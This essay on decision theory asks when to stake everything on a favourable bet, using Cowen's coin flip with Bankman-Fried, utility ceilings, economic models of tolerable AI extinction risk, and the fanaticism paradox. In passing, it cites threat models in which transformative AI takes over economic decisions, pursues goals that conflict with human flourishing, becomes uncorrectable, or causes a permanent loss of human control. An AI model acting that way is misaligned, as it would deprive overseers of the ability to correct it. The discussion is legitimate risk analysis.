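# When to Stake Everything on a Bet with Very Favourable Odds: Payoff, Consent and Confidence

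## What does it mean to bet everything at favourable odds?

Someone who bets at full stakes risks everything they have, so a loss leaves them nothing to bet with again. The odds are favourable when the possible gain exceeds the possible loss, with each weighted by its probability. A simple rule from decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, recommends taking a surprising number of these bets. Such a bet can also risk other people's lives and property along with the gambler's own, which makes it an ethical question. Whole civilisations have come to face this choice in practice, most recently in the dispute over whether to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.

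On 6 January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried about an extreme gamble (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, 2022). Bankman-Fried then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was a prominent donor in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with money and careers. He had agreed that he was a fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian, someone who judges acts by the total well-being they produce. Cowen asked whether such a person should be risk-neutral about social welfare, caring only about the average result of a gamble and not about how widely the results spread. Bankman-Fried said yes, and that he felt very strongly about it. Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance that a second Earth comes into being somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play,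 and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing.

Bankman-Fried first said he was assuming that the two Earths were in universes that could not interact, because otherwise people from the first might have colonised the second anyway, and duplicating the planet would not double the value. When Cowen granted this, Bankman-Fried asked how anyone would really know that this was the offer, but set the question aside and said to "take the pure hypothetical". He never gave a plain yes, but his reply to Cowen's next objection is hard to read as anything but acceptance. Cowen objected that repeated play would leave nothing (each round cuts the chance that anything survives roughly in half), and Bankman-Fried replied that it might lead instead to "an enormously valuable existence".

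Cowen had referred in his objection to the St. Petersburg paradox, which Nicolas Bernoulli introduced in a 1713 letter. In the game, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The player receives $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible ending adds $1 to the average payout, and there is no last possible ending, so the average is infinite. Yet almost nobody would pay much to play.

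### The arithmetic

The stake is what a loss would take away; in Cowen's game it is the Earth and everyone on it. Give it the value 1. The payoff ratio, R, is the value held after a win divided by the value staked, so a second Earth as good as the first makes R = 2. (R includes the original stake. At R = 2 the profit is 1.) The chance of winning is p and the chance of loss is 1 − p. Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If a loss leaves nothing at all, then:

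expected value of the bet = p × R + (1 − p) × 0 = pR

If refusing is safe, it leaves the stake at 1, so someone who goes by expected value alone accepts whenever pR is greater than 1. Cowen's game meets this condition, since 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, an average gain of 2%.

Because pR must exceed 1, p must exceed 1/R, so the chance of loss must stay below 1 − 1/R. This limit, the break-even risk, is 50% when R = 2, 90% when R = 10 and 99.9% when R = 1,000. At R = 10, a person who follows the rule would take any risk of total loss below 90%.

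Those figures assume that a loss is worth zero, but some losses could be worse than nothing, such as a future of lasting misery. If such a loss has the value −L, the break-even risk becomes (R − 1)/(R + L). With R = 10 and L = 10, it is 45% instead of 90%.

Bankman-Fried's fraud trial produced two more versions of the coin flip. Caroline Ellison, who had run his trading firm Alameda Research, testified that he would be happy to flip a coin if tails destroyed the world and heads made it "twice as good", as Weiss reported in *FTX was a boys' club* (2023). With a fair coin and R = 2, pR is exactly 1, so expected value gives no reason to play or to refuse. Judge Lewis Kaplan's description at the sentencing in March 2024 fits the rule better. According to Blockworks' *SBF's ambitions went too far, judge says when handing down 25-year sentence*, Kaplan called him a man willing to flip for life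 and civilisation on Earth if the chances of escaping catastrophe were "imperceptibly greater". The rule permits that bet because any edge is enough. The interview remains better evidence of how Bankman-Fried reasoned, since Ellison was recalling his attitude and Kaplan was characterising it.

An edge this thin is easy to lose. With p at 51%, R has to exceed about 1.96, so Cowen's game becomes a losing one if the second Earth is worth less than 96% of the first. Bankman-Fried's caveat about colonisation, which he apologised for as a party pooper's point, could therefore settle the answer. The question he dismissed matters as much. If there is a 4% chance that a win only leaves the first Earth standing, the expected value drops just below 1, and someone following the rule would refuse to play.

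It also matters what R measures, because utility, the number decision theorists use for how good an outcome is, need not rise in proportion to money. They therefore replace expected value with expected utility, the average utility of the outcomes weighted by probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives an example of diminishing returns in which a person values an even chance of €100 at only €30, so the first €30 are worth as much to that person as the remaining €70.

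It is hard to say what a doubling would look like when the stake is a planet. *Flipping Out*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum in defence of taking the bet, argues that most people picture far too small a prize. The stake is everyone alive plus all the value that the future might hold, and the essay holds that neither twice as many people nor twice as much happiness comes close to matching it. A large enough prize might be a world where nobody ages, people eat only for fun, everyone is much cleverer and wiser, and suffering has almost disappeared. The coin flip looks less mad with a prize like that. But if a true doubling is that hard to supply, very few real offers reach R = 2, and a person who thinks they have found one has probably left something out of the stake.

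One reader who replied to the essay was sympathetic but declined the bet. Even with all factual uncertainty set aside, this reader was not confident enough in the rule of maximising expected value to wager the universe on it, and raising p does not reduce that doubt.

### What a loss takes away

Venture investors routinely back companies that will probably fail. Suppose a fund spreads its money equally over twenty start-ups, each with a one-in-ten chance of returning twenty times the investment and otherwise worth nothing. For each company, pR is 2. If the companies succeed or fail independently, the chance that all twenty fail is about 12%, and a single success recovers all the money invested. If the fund instead put everything into one of those companies, the expected value would be the same, but the chance of ruin would be 90%.

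Harry Markowitz and James Tobin developed portfolio analysis in the 1950s to handle differences like this one. An investor who uses it looks at the spread of possible returns as well as their average, and most investors will accept a lower average for a narrower spread. Holding several investments protects an investor only if they don't all fail together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three safety valves in one factory hall, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure. It would be a mistake to multiply those chances and expect all three to fail only one time in a billion, because a single fire could destroy them all.

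Cowen's game does not let anyone stake a twentieth of the Earth on the coin and keep the rest in reserve. Many bets that look total do leave a reserve. The essay *Kelly Criterion is for Cowards* observes that readers who lost every cent in the bank would mostly still have years of earnings ahead of them, and friends, family and government services to fall back on. Someone whose future earnings exceed their savings stakes less than half of their total resources when they bet all their savings.

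When a bet really does stake everything, a loss leaves no income to rebuild from and no chance to try again at the same good odds. Nobody can learn from what went wrong either, which is perhaps the easiest consequence to overlook. Much of what engineers know about safety comes from accidents. Before car airbags came into mass use around 1990, engineers tested them in laboratory crashes with dummies of many body weights, including ones representing infants and pregnant women. Airbags still injured a considerable number of people, mostly in minor ways. The engineers then studied the real crashes and made such injuries much rarer. A bet that ends everything the first time it fails allows no such correction, so whoever decides has to judge the odds from theory and from experience with smaller things.

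### Three conditions

Three conditions might justify such a bet all the same.

- **The payoff is vastly larger than the stake.** This is meant to answer the objection that no gain could make up for the loss of everything.
- **The people affected want the bet taken.** This is meant to answer the objection that nobody has the right to gamble with other people's lives.
- **The good outcome is almost certain.** This is meant to answer the objection that a favourable average is worth little to people who stand a real chance of being wiped out.

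The last condition requires a high p and also confidence in the odds, meaning good grounds to trust the estimate of p. An estimate can be high without such grounds. An engineer may know from long records that one component fails once in a thousand uses, but have only expert guesswork behind the same figure for a new type of component. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the only clear-cut cases of known probability seem to be textbook ones, with coins and dice that everyone supposes to be fair. Cowen's game is of this kind, because the 51% is given in the story.

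In every other respect the game does badly. Its payoff is only a doubling, nobody has asked the inhabitants of the Earth for their consent, and the good outcome is barely more likely than the bad one. The expected value rule still favours playing, because it depends only on the product of the chance of winning, p, and the payoff, R. A larger payoff can therefore always make up for a smaller chance of winning. A 51% chance of doubling the world's value scores the same as roughly one chance in a thousand of making it a thousand times better. The rule does not require the good outcome to be almost certain, so anyone who wants that must add it as a separate condition.

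The product does not depend on whether the people at risk have agreed to the bet. The values of p and R may be the same for a person who risks their own savings and a person who secretly risks a neighbour's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that a reasonably complete ethics of risk must distinguish between risks that people take voluntarily, risks that others impose on them with their acceptance, and risks that others impose without it. It also argues that no account can do this if it treats a risk as only a set of outcomes and their probabilities.

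This omission matters most when the stake is a civilisation, because the person deciding is then risking what belongs to others. The FTX case was far smaller, and the jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, not of holding a view about coin flips, but the case does show the difference between risking one's own property and risking someone else's. Cowen's post *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* includes a report of Kaplan's words at the sentencing above the old exchange about the two Earths. According to that report, Kaplan said that Bankman-Fried knew Alameda was spending customer money on risky investments, political contributions and property, and that "The funds were not his to use". A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026. Associated Press' *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (2026) repeats Kaplan's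 count that customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion.

Bankman-Fried told the court he hoped customers would get all their money back. The hope had some basis. Rowe wrote in *Even in his final hour, Sam Bankman-Fried insisted FTX was a crisis* (2024) that FTX's caretaker chief executive had by then helped to recover some $7 billion and that rising cryptocurrency prices might make creditors whole. Kaplan refused to give him credit for this. His refusal fits the common view that people should judge a gamble ex ante, by the prospects it gave those exposed to it, and not only ex post, by how it turned out. If an engineer sends a heavy load over a bridge with a 50% chance of collapse and the bridge happens to hold, most people would still say the decision was wrong.

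FTX's customers could claim against what was left of the company. If a bet staked a whole civilisation and lost, neither claimants nor assets would remain, so any agreement the bet needs has to come beforehand.

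## How large must the payoff be to justify a chance of losing everything?

For anyone who goes by expected value, a larger payoff always justifies a larger risk. But the payoff ratio, R, is easy to overestimate. The stake includes the whole future that a loss would cancel, which may be worth far more than the world today. And most of what people could win, especially wealth, brings diminishing returns.

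### What would double the world's value?

Cowen's game offers a second Earth, and how much that adds depends on what the first would have become. Suppose the first Earth's people would eventually have settled a hundred planets, each as good as their own. One more planet raises the value of that future from 100 to 101, so R is 1.01 and the break-even risk is about 1%. If the second Earth instead comes with a whole future of its own, in a place the first could never reach, R is 2. Cowen's 49% chance of destruction is acceptable only in this second case.

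The Effective Altruism Forum essay defending the coin flip also counts the whole future as part of the stake, so it requires a prize as large as a world without ageing. If someone would still refuse the bet, the essay argues that the prize must be too small, because a true doubling would tempt them.

The reply is correct, but largely because decision theorists usually define utility by the gambles a person would accept. If destruction counts as zero, a prize is "twice as good as the present" when the person is indifferent between keeping what they have and tossing a fair coin for the prize. If they refuse a coin slightly biased in their favour, then by definition the prize is less than twice as good for them. So it isn't irrational to accept such a coin toss for a prize that is twice as good, but the definition doesn't help anyone recognise which prizes are that good.

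If value instead means something people can measure separately from gambles, such as the sum of everyone's well-being, the essay's reply is no longer convincing. A person can agree that the prize is twice as good and still decline an even chance of winning it or losing everything, because they care about the chance of ruin as well as the average outcome.

Large enough prizes are harder to find for later flips. After one win, the next prize must double the value of a world that has already lost its ageing and most of its pain. The essay's only example is an end to the suffering of all animals. It predicts that after a modest number of wins the universe would be so good that no offer could justify risking it. This implies that value has a ceiling, which matters on the first flip too. If the best possible world is only one and a half times as good as the future people can already expect, no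 prize reaches R = 2, and the break-even risk can never exceed a third.

Existing dangers also affect the calculation, because they lower the expected value of the future being staked. If humanity had only a 50% chance of surviving without the bet, a prize that removed the danger would double that expected value without improving anyone's daily life.

### The ceiling on wealth

Finding out how high the ceiling is requires comparing a better life with being alive at all. Economists do this using the money people demand for accepting small extra risks of death. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from a typical American estimate of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 for each year of life. Consumption per person is around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption.

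Economists commonly describe diminishing returns with a single number, relative risk aversion, written γ. When a person's consumption doubles, the next dollar becomes half as valuable if γ = 1, a quarter as valuable if γ = 2 and an eighth as valuable if γ = 3. When γ = 1, utility is logarithmic, which means it rises by the same amount each time consumption doubles.

Let consumption today be 1 and let extinction have the value zero. The utility of consuming c is then:

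- γ = 1: 6 + ln c
- γ = 2: 7 − 1/c
- γ = 3: 6.5 − 1/(2c²)

Each formula gives a utility of 6 today, so a year of life is worth six years' consumption. The remaining numbers are calculated from Jones's figure. Suppose that refusing the bet leaves consumption unchanged and winning raises it 55-fold. With logarithmic utility, winning adds ln 55, or about 4, which raises utility from 6 to 10. The payoff ratio in utility is 10/6, or 1.67, and the break-even risk is 1 − 6/10 = 40%.

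With γ = 2, the term 1/c shrinks towards zero as consumption grows, so utility is bounded and approaches 7. The payoff ratio therefore can't exceed 7/6, and even infinite consumption justifies a risk of at most 1 − 6/7, about 14%. With γ = 3, the bound on utility is 6.5 and the largest justified risk is 1 − 6/6.5, about 8%.

The same steps give the break-even risk for other gains. The column for plain expected value treats utility as proportional to consumption.

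| Consumption after a win | Plain expected value | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 50% | 10.4% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| 10 times | 90% | 27.7% | 13.0% | 7.6% |
| 55 times | 98.2% | 40.0% | 14.1% | 7.7% |
| 1 million times | 99.9999% | 69.7% | 14.3% | 7.7% |
| Infinite | 100% | 100% | 14.3% | 7.7% |

At γ = 2, doubling consumption justifies more than half the risk that infinite wealth would. Raising the gain from tenfold to infinite adds little more than one percentage point to the justifiable risk. The forum essay was therefore right that doubling utility is a far better offer than it sounds. With logarithmic utility, consumption has to rise about 400-fold to double utility, and at γ = 2 or 3 no increase in consumption is enough.

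This result depends on the strong claim that the average American life, with a utility of 6 against a ceiling of 7, is already 86% as good as the best life money could buy. The evidence for that comes from people trading small risks for modest sums, and the formula extrapolates from those choices to a level of wealth nobody has experienced. Someone who hopes for greater wisdom or freedom from pain could also object that these aren't just more consumption. The ceiling applies to wealth, so other kinds of payoff need a separate argument.

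The acceptable risk also varies between people. Jones points out that the poor should be more willing to gamble because extra consumption benefits them more. In the γ = 2 formula, someone who lives on half the average has a utility of 5, and infinite wealth would justify a 29% risk of death. For someone on a third of the average, the figure is 43%. The same bet can therefore be worth taking for a poor person but not for a rich one.

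### Jones's two models

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the final version of which appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights*, Jones models when society should continue with advanced AI and when it should stop. In the simpler model, society chooses how long to run the technology. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and brings a 1% chance of human extinction. Because growth is ten times the risk, one more year of use is worth the risk as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years' consumption. A year of life is initially worth six years' consumption, and its value rises as people grow richer, since they then have more to lose and get less from each extra dollar.

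With logarithmic utility it takes 40 years to reach ten. By then consumption has risen 55-fold, and humanity has run a one-in-three risk of extinction. That risk is lower than the 40% in the table because society stops once another year would do more harm than good, well before the total risk cancels out the total gain. With γ = 2 society stops after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen 57% at a 4% risk of extinction. With γ = 3 it stops after 2.4 years.

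Jones then raises the yearly risk to 2%. The ratio of growth to risk falls to five, below the starting value of six, so society should never switch the technology on, whatever γ is. Jones says he made up both risk figures. Since the best policy changes from 40 years of use to none depending on which figure is used, the logarithmic case gives very little practical guidance.

His richer model is closer to a bet at full stakes. Adopting the technology carries a single, immediate risk of killing everyone. A planner compares total welfare without the AI to total welfare with it, and the cut-off is one minus the ratio between them, the same formula as the break-even risk. If society refuses, consumption still grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. If it accepts and survives, growth jumps to 10% a year, or consumption becomes infinite at once.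 Jones also tries each case with mortality cut in half. His cut-offs are:

| | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

For infinite consumption at γ = 2, the cut-off is 7.1%, half the 14.3% in the earlier table. In that table, consumption stayed frozen if people refused the bet. Here consumption keeps growing after a refusal, so people approach the ceiling anyway and the AI only gets them there sooner. Jones's formula multiplies the limit for frozen consumption, 1/(1 + 6(γ − 1)), by a factor for ordinary growth. That factor is a half at γ = 2, which reduces 14.3% to 7.1%, and a third at γ = 3, which reduces 7.7% to 2.6%.

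When γ is 1 or less, utility is unbounded, and a chance of infinite consumption justifies any risk of annihilation short of certainty. Jones calls this unappealing and sees it as a reason to prefer values above 1. Unbounded utility also allows the paradox of tiny probabilities, in which a minute chance of a large enough prize outweighs a safe and excellent life.

### Why a similar model allows almost no risk

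The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask nearly the same question in *The Economics of p(doom)* and get far lower cut-offs. They consider transformative AI, meaning AI that could do every economically valuable task better than people. In their scenarios, it takes over the decisions that run the economy, and growth rises from 1.75% a year to as much as 40%. Extinction can follow if the AI's goals conflict with human flourishing from the start, or if they fit at first but go wrong later, when they can no longer be corrected.

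If growth rises to 30% and the planner discounts future welfare by 3% a year, a planner with logarithmic utility accepts an immediate extinction risk of about 45%. The risk accepted drops to about 0.28% at γ = 1.5 and about 0.001% at γ = 2.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate how far off certain extinction would have to be for the planner to accept it in exchange for faster growth. The minimum delay is 42 years with logarithmic utility and 379 years at γ = 2. It is hard to take as a guide a planner who would give up all of humanity's later future for four decades of fast-growing consumption, and this counts against logarithmic utility much as Jones's infinite case does.

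At γ = 2, though, the figure of 0.001% is thousands of times smaller than Jones's cut-offs, and differences in growth or discounting can't explain that. The gap seems to come from what each model assumes about the value of life today. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of bare subsistence, and count life at subsistence as no better than death. Their tables imply that people start at around 47,000 times subsistence. At γ = 2, a year of life is then worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. Present life would already be 99.998% as good as the best possible life, so winning the bet could add almost nothing.

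That starting point looks implausible. If Americans consume about $40,000 a year, as Jones says, a level 47,000 times lower is less than a dollar a year, which nobody could live on. With Jones's value of six and everything else in the scenario unchanged, the tolerated risk at γ = 2 is about 8%. The one-in-a-hundred-thousand figure therefore deserves little weight, but the steep fall in tolerated risk between γ = 1 and γ = 2 appears in both models.

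They also agree that when γ is above 1, a patient society should accept less risk to become richer. In Growiec and Prettner's results for γ = 2, the tolerated risk falls from about 0.0013% when the planner discounts the future at 5% a year to about 0.0002% at 0.2% a year. Given enough time, ordinary growth brings people close to the ceiling on utility, so a planner who cares about the distant future has much to lose and little to gain. With logarithmic utility, the tolerated risk instead rises from 34% to 88% as the discount rate falls, because the gain from faster growth keeps increasing forever.

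Since so much depends on the exchange rate between consumption and survival, an economist may prefer not to set one. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models a lab that devotes its computing power to safety research before following its original development path. One version gives up 13% of the value of customer services over five years and leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Gan reports the lost services and the risk separately. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan defines catastrophe as a permanent loss of human control, which need not mean extinction. If it were as bad as extinction, an 8% risk would be just above Jones's cut-off for infinite consumption at γ = 2 and well below his cut-offs for longer lives. A 75% risk would exceed every figure in his table except the two for infinite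 consumption with near-logarithmic utility.

### Longer lives and more people

In Jones's model, halving mortality justifies a larger existential risk than making everyone infinitely rich. At γ = 2, infinite consumption raises the cut-off for acceptable risk from 4.9% to 7.1%, while halving mortality raises it to 29%. People benefit less from each extra dollar as they get richer, but a second century of life can be as good as the first. Jones describes lower mortality as "in the same units" as existential risk, since both change a person's chance of being alive next year.

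In the model, if consumption stays level, total welfare is a year's utility divided by the sum of the discount rate (1%, net of births) and the mortality rate. Without the AI, mortality is also 1%, so the sum is 2%. Halving mortality lowers the sum to 1.5%, which raises welfare by a third. R is then 4/3, so the break-even risk is 25% even with no gain in consumption.

Discounting also limits this gain, because a planner who discounts each year by 1% gives little weight to the later centuries of a very long life. If nobody died, the sum would be 1%, R would be 2 and the break-even risk would be 50%. Adding infinite consumption would raise that risk to only 54% at γ = 2.

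Jones removes most of that ceiling by setting the net discount rate at −0.45%. For an AI that brings infinite consumption and halves mortality, the cut-off is then above 90% even at γ = 3. This is almost entirely because welfare is divided by the sum of the discount rate and mortality. Halving mortality shrinks that sum from 0.55% to 0.05%, which makes welfare about eleven times larger. Without the mortality gain, the same change in discounting lowers the cut-off at γ = 2 from 7.1% to 3.1%. Concern for the distant future can therefore raise or lower the cut-off, depending on whether a win would lengthen lives.

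Some of the gain comes from there being more people. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so the population grows when people live longer. His simplest illustration has a constant number of births each year and no discounting. Doubling everyone's lifespan then doubles the number of people alive at any time, and a utilitarian would accept a 50% risk of extinction for it. A utilitarian who adds up everyone's well-being can accept even greater risks for larger populations. On that view, twice as many equally happy people are twice as good, however many there are already, so the value of adding people has no upper limit.

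Philosophers and economists dispute this. Growiec and Prettner contrast maximising total utility with maximising average utility, under which a million equally happy planets are no better than one. The forum essay favours the coin flip, but predicts that one more flourishing mind will add almost no value once every kind of good life exists. Person-affecting views count only people who exist now, so extra people add nothing to the payoff and unborn generations are not part of the stake, but longer lives for people already here still count. Someone who holds such a view may therefore accept a very high risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has used this approach to set a cut-off for acceptable risk, based on the life expectancy of people now alive.

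Those who do count future people must count them in both the payoff and the stake. A win that fills a million planets gives R = 1,000,000 only if refusing the bet would leave humanity on one planet for good. If a cautious civilisation would have settled the same planets a few centuries later, the stake also includes nearly all those people, and R is close to 1.

Jones raises a different doubt about his own result. His planner treats the death of a tenth of the population as no worse than a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies, because each person faces the same risk either way. Many people feel that the chance of extinction is worse, and Jones accepts that this could justify lower cut-offs. One reason for this view is that if one person in ten dies, the survivors can still raise children, rebuild and learn from what happened. Growiec and Prettner also cite an evolutionary argument by the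 economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson that natural selection favours more caution towards a risk that strikes everyone together than towards equal risks that strike people separately.

If only the survival of humanity as a whole counts, curing disease no longer offsets much extinction risk. An AI could still help by preventing engineered pandemics or nuclear war, but Growiec and Prettner argue that these dangers are too small for removing them to offset the risk from AI. They put humanity's expected lifespan at a few hundred thousand years or more if it faced only natural dangers, and they think weapons shorten this by perhaps a factor of ten to a hundred, which still leaves thousands of years. They add that AI might make these other dangers worse. Longer lives therefore avoid the ceiling that applies to wealth only for someone willing to trade many separate deaths against the death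 of everyone at once.

### What size alone can justify

Using Jones's value of life, and assuming consumption would otherwise stay constant, a person with logarithmic utility would accept Cowen's 49% risk of extinction only if consumption rose about 320-fold. If γ exceeds about 1.17, no amount of wealth is enough. Growiec and Prettner treat 1.5 as a realistic value, and Jones notes that a large literature in economics uses values above 1, so wealth alone almost certainly can't justify a 49% risk, though it could justify a risk of a few per cent. Nearly doubling everyone's lifespan could justify the 49% risk if later years count as much as earlier ones and extinction is no worse than the individual deaths it involves.

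Even when a payoff is large enough to make a risk acceptable, reducing the risk can still be worth a large sacrifice. Growiec and Prettner's planner with logarithmic utility, who would accept a 45% risk for 30% growth, would also give up 87.5% of consumption every year, for ever, to remove an immediate 10% risk. At that rate of growth, consumption would run about seven years behind where it would otherwise have been. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. In most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified even if future generations count for nothing. A large payoff can make the bet better than refusing for ever, but it can't justify taking the bet at today's risk if people could first make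 it safer at a reasonable cost.

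## Can a person who accepts every excellent bet be led to a terrible one?

Suppose a bet multiplies the stake by ten and fails only once in a thousand times. Hardly anyone would turn it down. But someone who accepts enough of these bets in a row is almost certain to lose everything, as Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023).

In their story, a dying person receives a ticket from God for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999 and nothing otherwise. He then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², a thousand years with probability 0.999³, and so on. After n trades, the ticket gives 10ⁿ years with probability 0.999ⁿ. The person makes 50,000 trades within an hour and dies that night.

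| Trades made | Years of life if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 1 followed by 100 zeros | 90.5% |
| 693 | 1 followed by 693 zeros | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1 followed by 10,000 zeros | 4.5 in 100,000 |
| 50,000 | 1 followed by 50,000 zeros | about 2 in 10²² |

Each of these trades meets the three conditions for staking everything. The payoff ratio is 10, the chance of winning is 99.9%, and the only person at risk has agreed. Since pR is 9.99, each trade also multiplies the person's expected years of life almost tenfold. Yet the chance of surviving 693 trades in a row is only about 50%. A series of bets can therefore fail the condition on the chance of winning even if every bet in it meets that condition.

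A limit on the total risk would help, but the person would then have to turn down, at some point, a trade just as good as the one before. The problem can also arise with a single trade. The devil could offer the 10,000th ticket straight away in exchange for a sure year of life, and someone who thinks that every trade is an improvement seems committed to accepting.

### Three ways out

Beckstead and Thomas prove that there are only three ways to respond. A reckless person takes the last ticket, because they would give up any sure good, however large, for an arbitrarily small chance of a big enough prize. A timid person refuses one of the trades, because at some point they won't accept a tiny drop in probability, however large the prize. Anyone who would make every trade but still prefers the sure year to the last ticket has to give up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B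 and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

In a comment on Tomi Francis's summary of the paper, one reader chose this last option, giving up transitivity, and pointed to sets of dice in which each die tends to beat the next and the last tends to beat the first. Someone who always prefers the option more likely to turn out better would have circular preferences here. Each new ticket is more likely to beat the previous one than to lose to it, but from the 693rd trade onwards the sure year is more likely to beat the ticket. They would pay a small fee to swap the 693rd ticket for the sure year, then start trading again, and could repeat this until they ran out of money. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give up transitivity, but they think their paradox gives others a fair reason to take the idea more seriously.

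Timidity looks more sensible, and a ceiling on utility is the most natural explanation for it. Once a ticket is worth more than 99.9% of the best possible life, no prize can make up for another 0.1% risk, so the person stops accepting bets. But suppose ten billion happy years come extremely close to the ceiling, and someone must choose between two coin tosses. The first gives ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The other gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The timid person may have to choose the first toss to avoid the extra second of misery.

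Timidity also conflicts with some easy choices. Imagine a raffle with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Someone changes it so that a winning draw saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives the other 1%. That is clearly better, since a winning draw saves at worst one life fewer than before. They then repeat the change, each time multiplying the usual number of lives by ten and taking one life away from the rare bad case. After a thousand changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. Every change was an improvement, yet a timid person may hold that the original raffle was no worse than the final one.

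A ceiling on the value of the whole world creates a different problem. If enough good things happened long ago in distant galaxies, the world may already be close to its ceiling, so greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people would add almost nothing to its value. Beckstead and Thomas find this hard to believe, because nothing anyone does on Earth can affect those galaxies.

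Another way to be timid is to ignore very small probabilities, as Nicolas Bernoulli suggested in 1714. But if the person on the deathbed ignores any chance below 1 in 100,000, they will still make about 11,500 trades before they stop, and by then they are almost certain to die. A higher threshold would stop them sooner, but near any threshold a tiny difference in probability matters more than any difference in the prize.

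Recklessness has its own problems. A reckless person can construct a gamble, like the St. Petersburg game, that they prefer to each of its possible results. Whatever finite prize they won, they would give it up to play again. They would also prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a far-future civilisation that can either build an excellent society or research ways to achieve infinite value, though it believes that achieving infinite value is almost certainly impossible. If its people were reckless, they would probably spend nearly all their resources on the research, and continue for as long as they had any doubt that it was impossible.

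Being unsure which view is right may not protect a person from recklessness. A person who handles moral uncertainty by maximising expected utility adds up the utilities that each view assigns, weighted partly by their confidence in that view. If one view sets no upper limit on utility, the sum has no upper limit either, so even slight confidence in a reckless view makes the person reckless. Beckstead and Thomas treat this as a possible objection to handling moral uncertainty in that way. Someone could instead follow the one view they find most likely.

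### Is this a puzzle for everyone?

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that everyone faces such puzzles, whether or not they are utilitarians. *Puzzles for Some*, a reply posted online, argues that the puzzles trouble only people drawn to very formal theories of choice. The reply suggests letting chance decide when to stop, for example by drawing a ball from an urn before each trade and continuing only if it is a certain colour. If 99% of the balls are that colour, the person makes 99 trades on average and has about a 91% chance of living. The reply presents this as an appealing balance of risk and reward, and sees no need to treat each choice as a judgement about expected results.

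One commenter objected that it would be better to take a fixed number of tickets. That avoids near-certain death just as well and lets the person choose exactly how much risk to run, whereas an unlucky first draw would leave them with a single year. The author agreed that it probably would be better. Another commenter would also stop at a fixed number but found it hard to justify not taking one more, and thought the essay was really rejecting the need for a theory of which gambles are worth taking.

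The essay is right that people can act sensibly on their deathbed without a theory, but anyone who prefers stopping at 100 trades to stopping at 101 has still ranked two gambles, and Beckstead and Thomas's argument applies to that ranking. The urn doesn't avoid the difficulty either, because if the chance of continuing is above about 10%, the expected number of years is infinite and the person is playing a version of the St. Petersburg game.

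### The case for taking the last ticket

*In defense of fanaticism* (Hayden Wilkinson, 2020) argues for accepting recklessness, which Wilkinson calls fanaticism, because he thinks avoiding it is worse. His main example is a choice between two ways to spend $2,000. One charity would certainly prevent a death from malaria. The other researches an exotic form of matter that has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy minds to exist in the far future. Expected value favours the research even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

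Most people find this absurd, but Wilkinson replies that their intuitions about small probabilities are poor. He cites a study in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-a-hundred chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. In another study, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. The reply weakens both the argument from intuition and Wilkinson's own position, because his criticism of timidity relies on intuitions about small differences in probability.

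Wilkinson also argues that multiplying all the outcomes of two gambles by the same number shouldn't change how a person ranks them. Suppose someone prefers a 90% chance of saving two lives to saving one life for certain. They should then also prefer a 90% chance of saving 2,000 lives to saving 1,000 for certain, because every life counts equally. A person with a ceiling on utility will break this rule at some scale. Wilkinson shows that anyone who keeps the rule but rejects fanaticism must let an arbitrarily small difference in probability outweigh any difference in value. One answer is that a cautious person may value the thousandth life as much as the first but be less willing to risk a thousand lives than to risk one.

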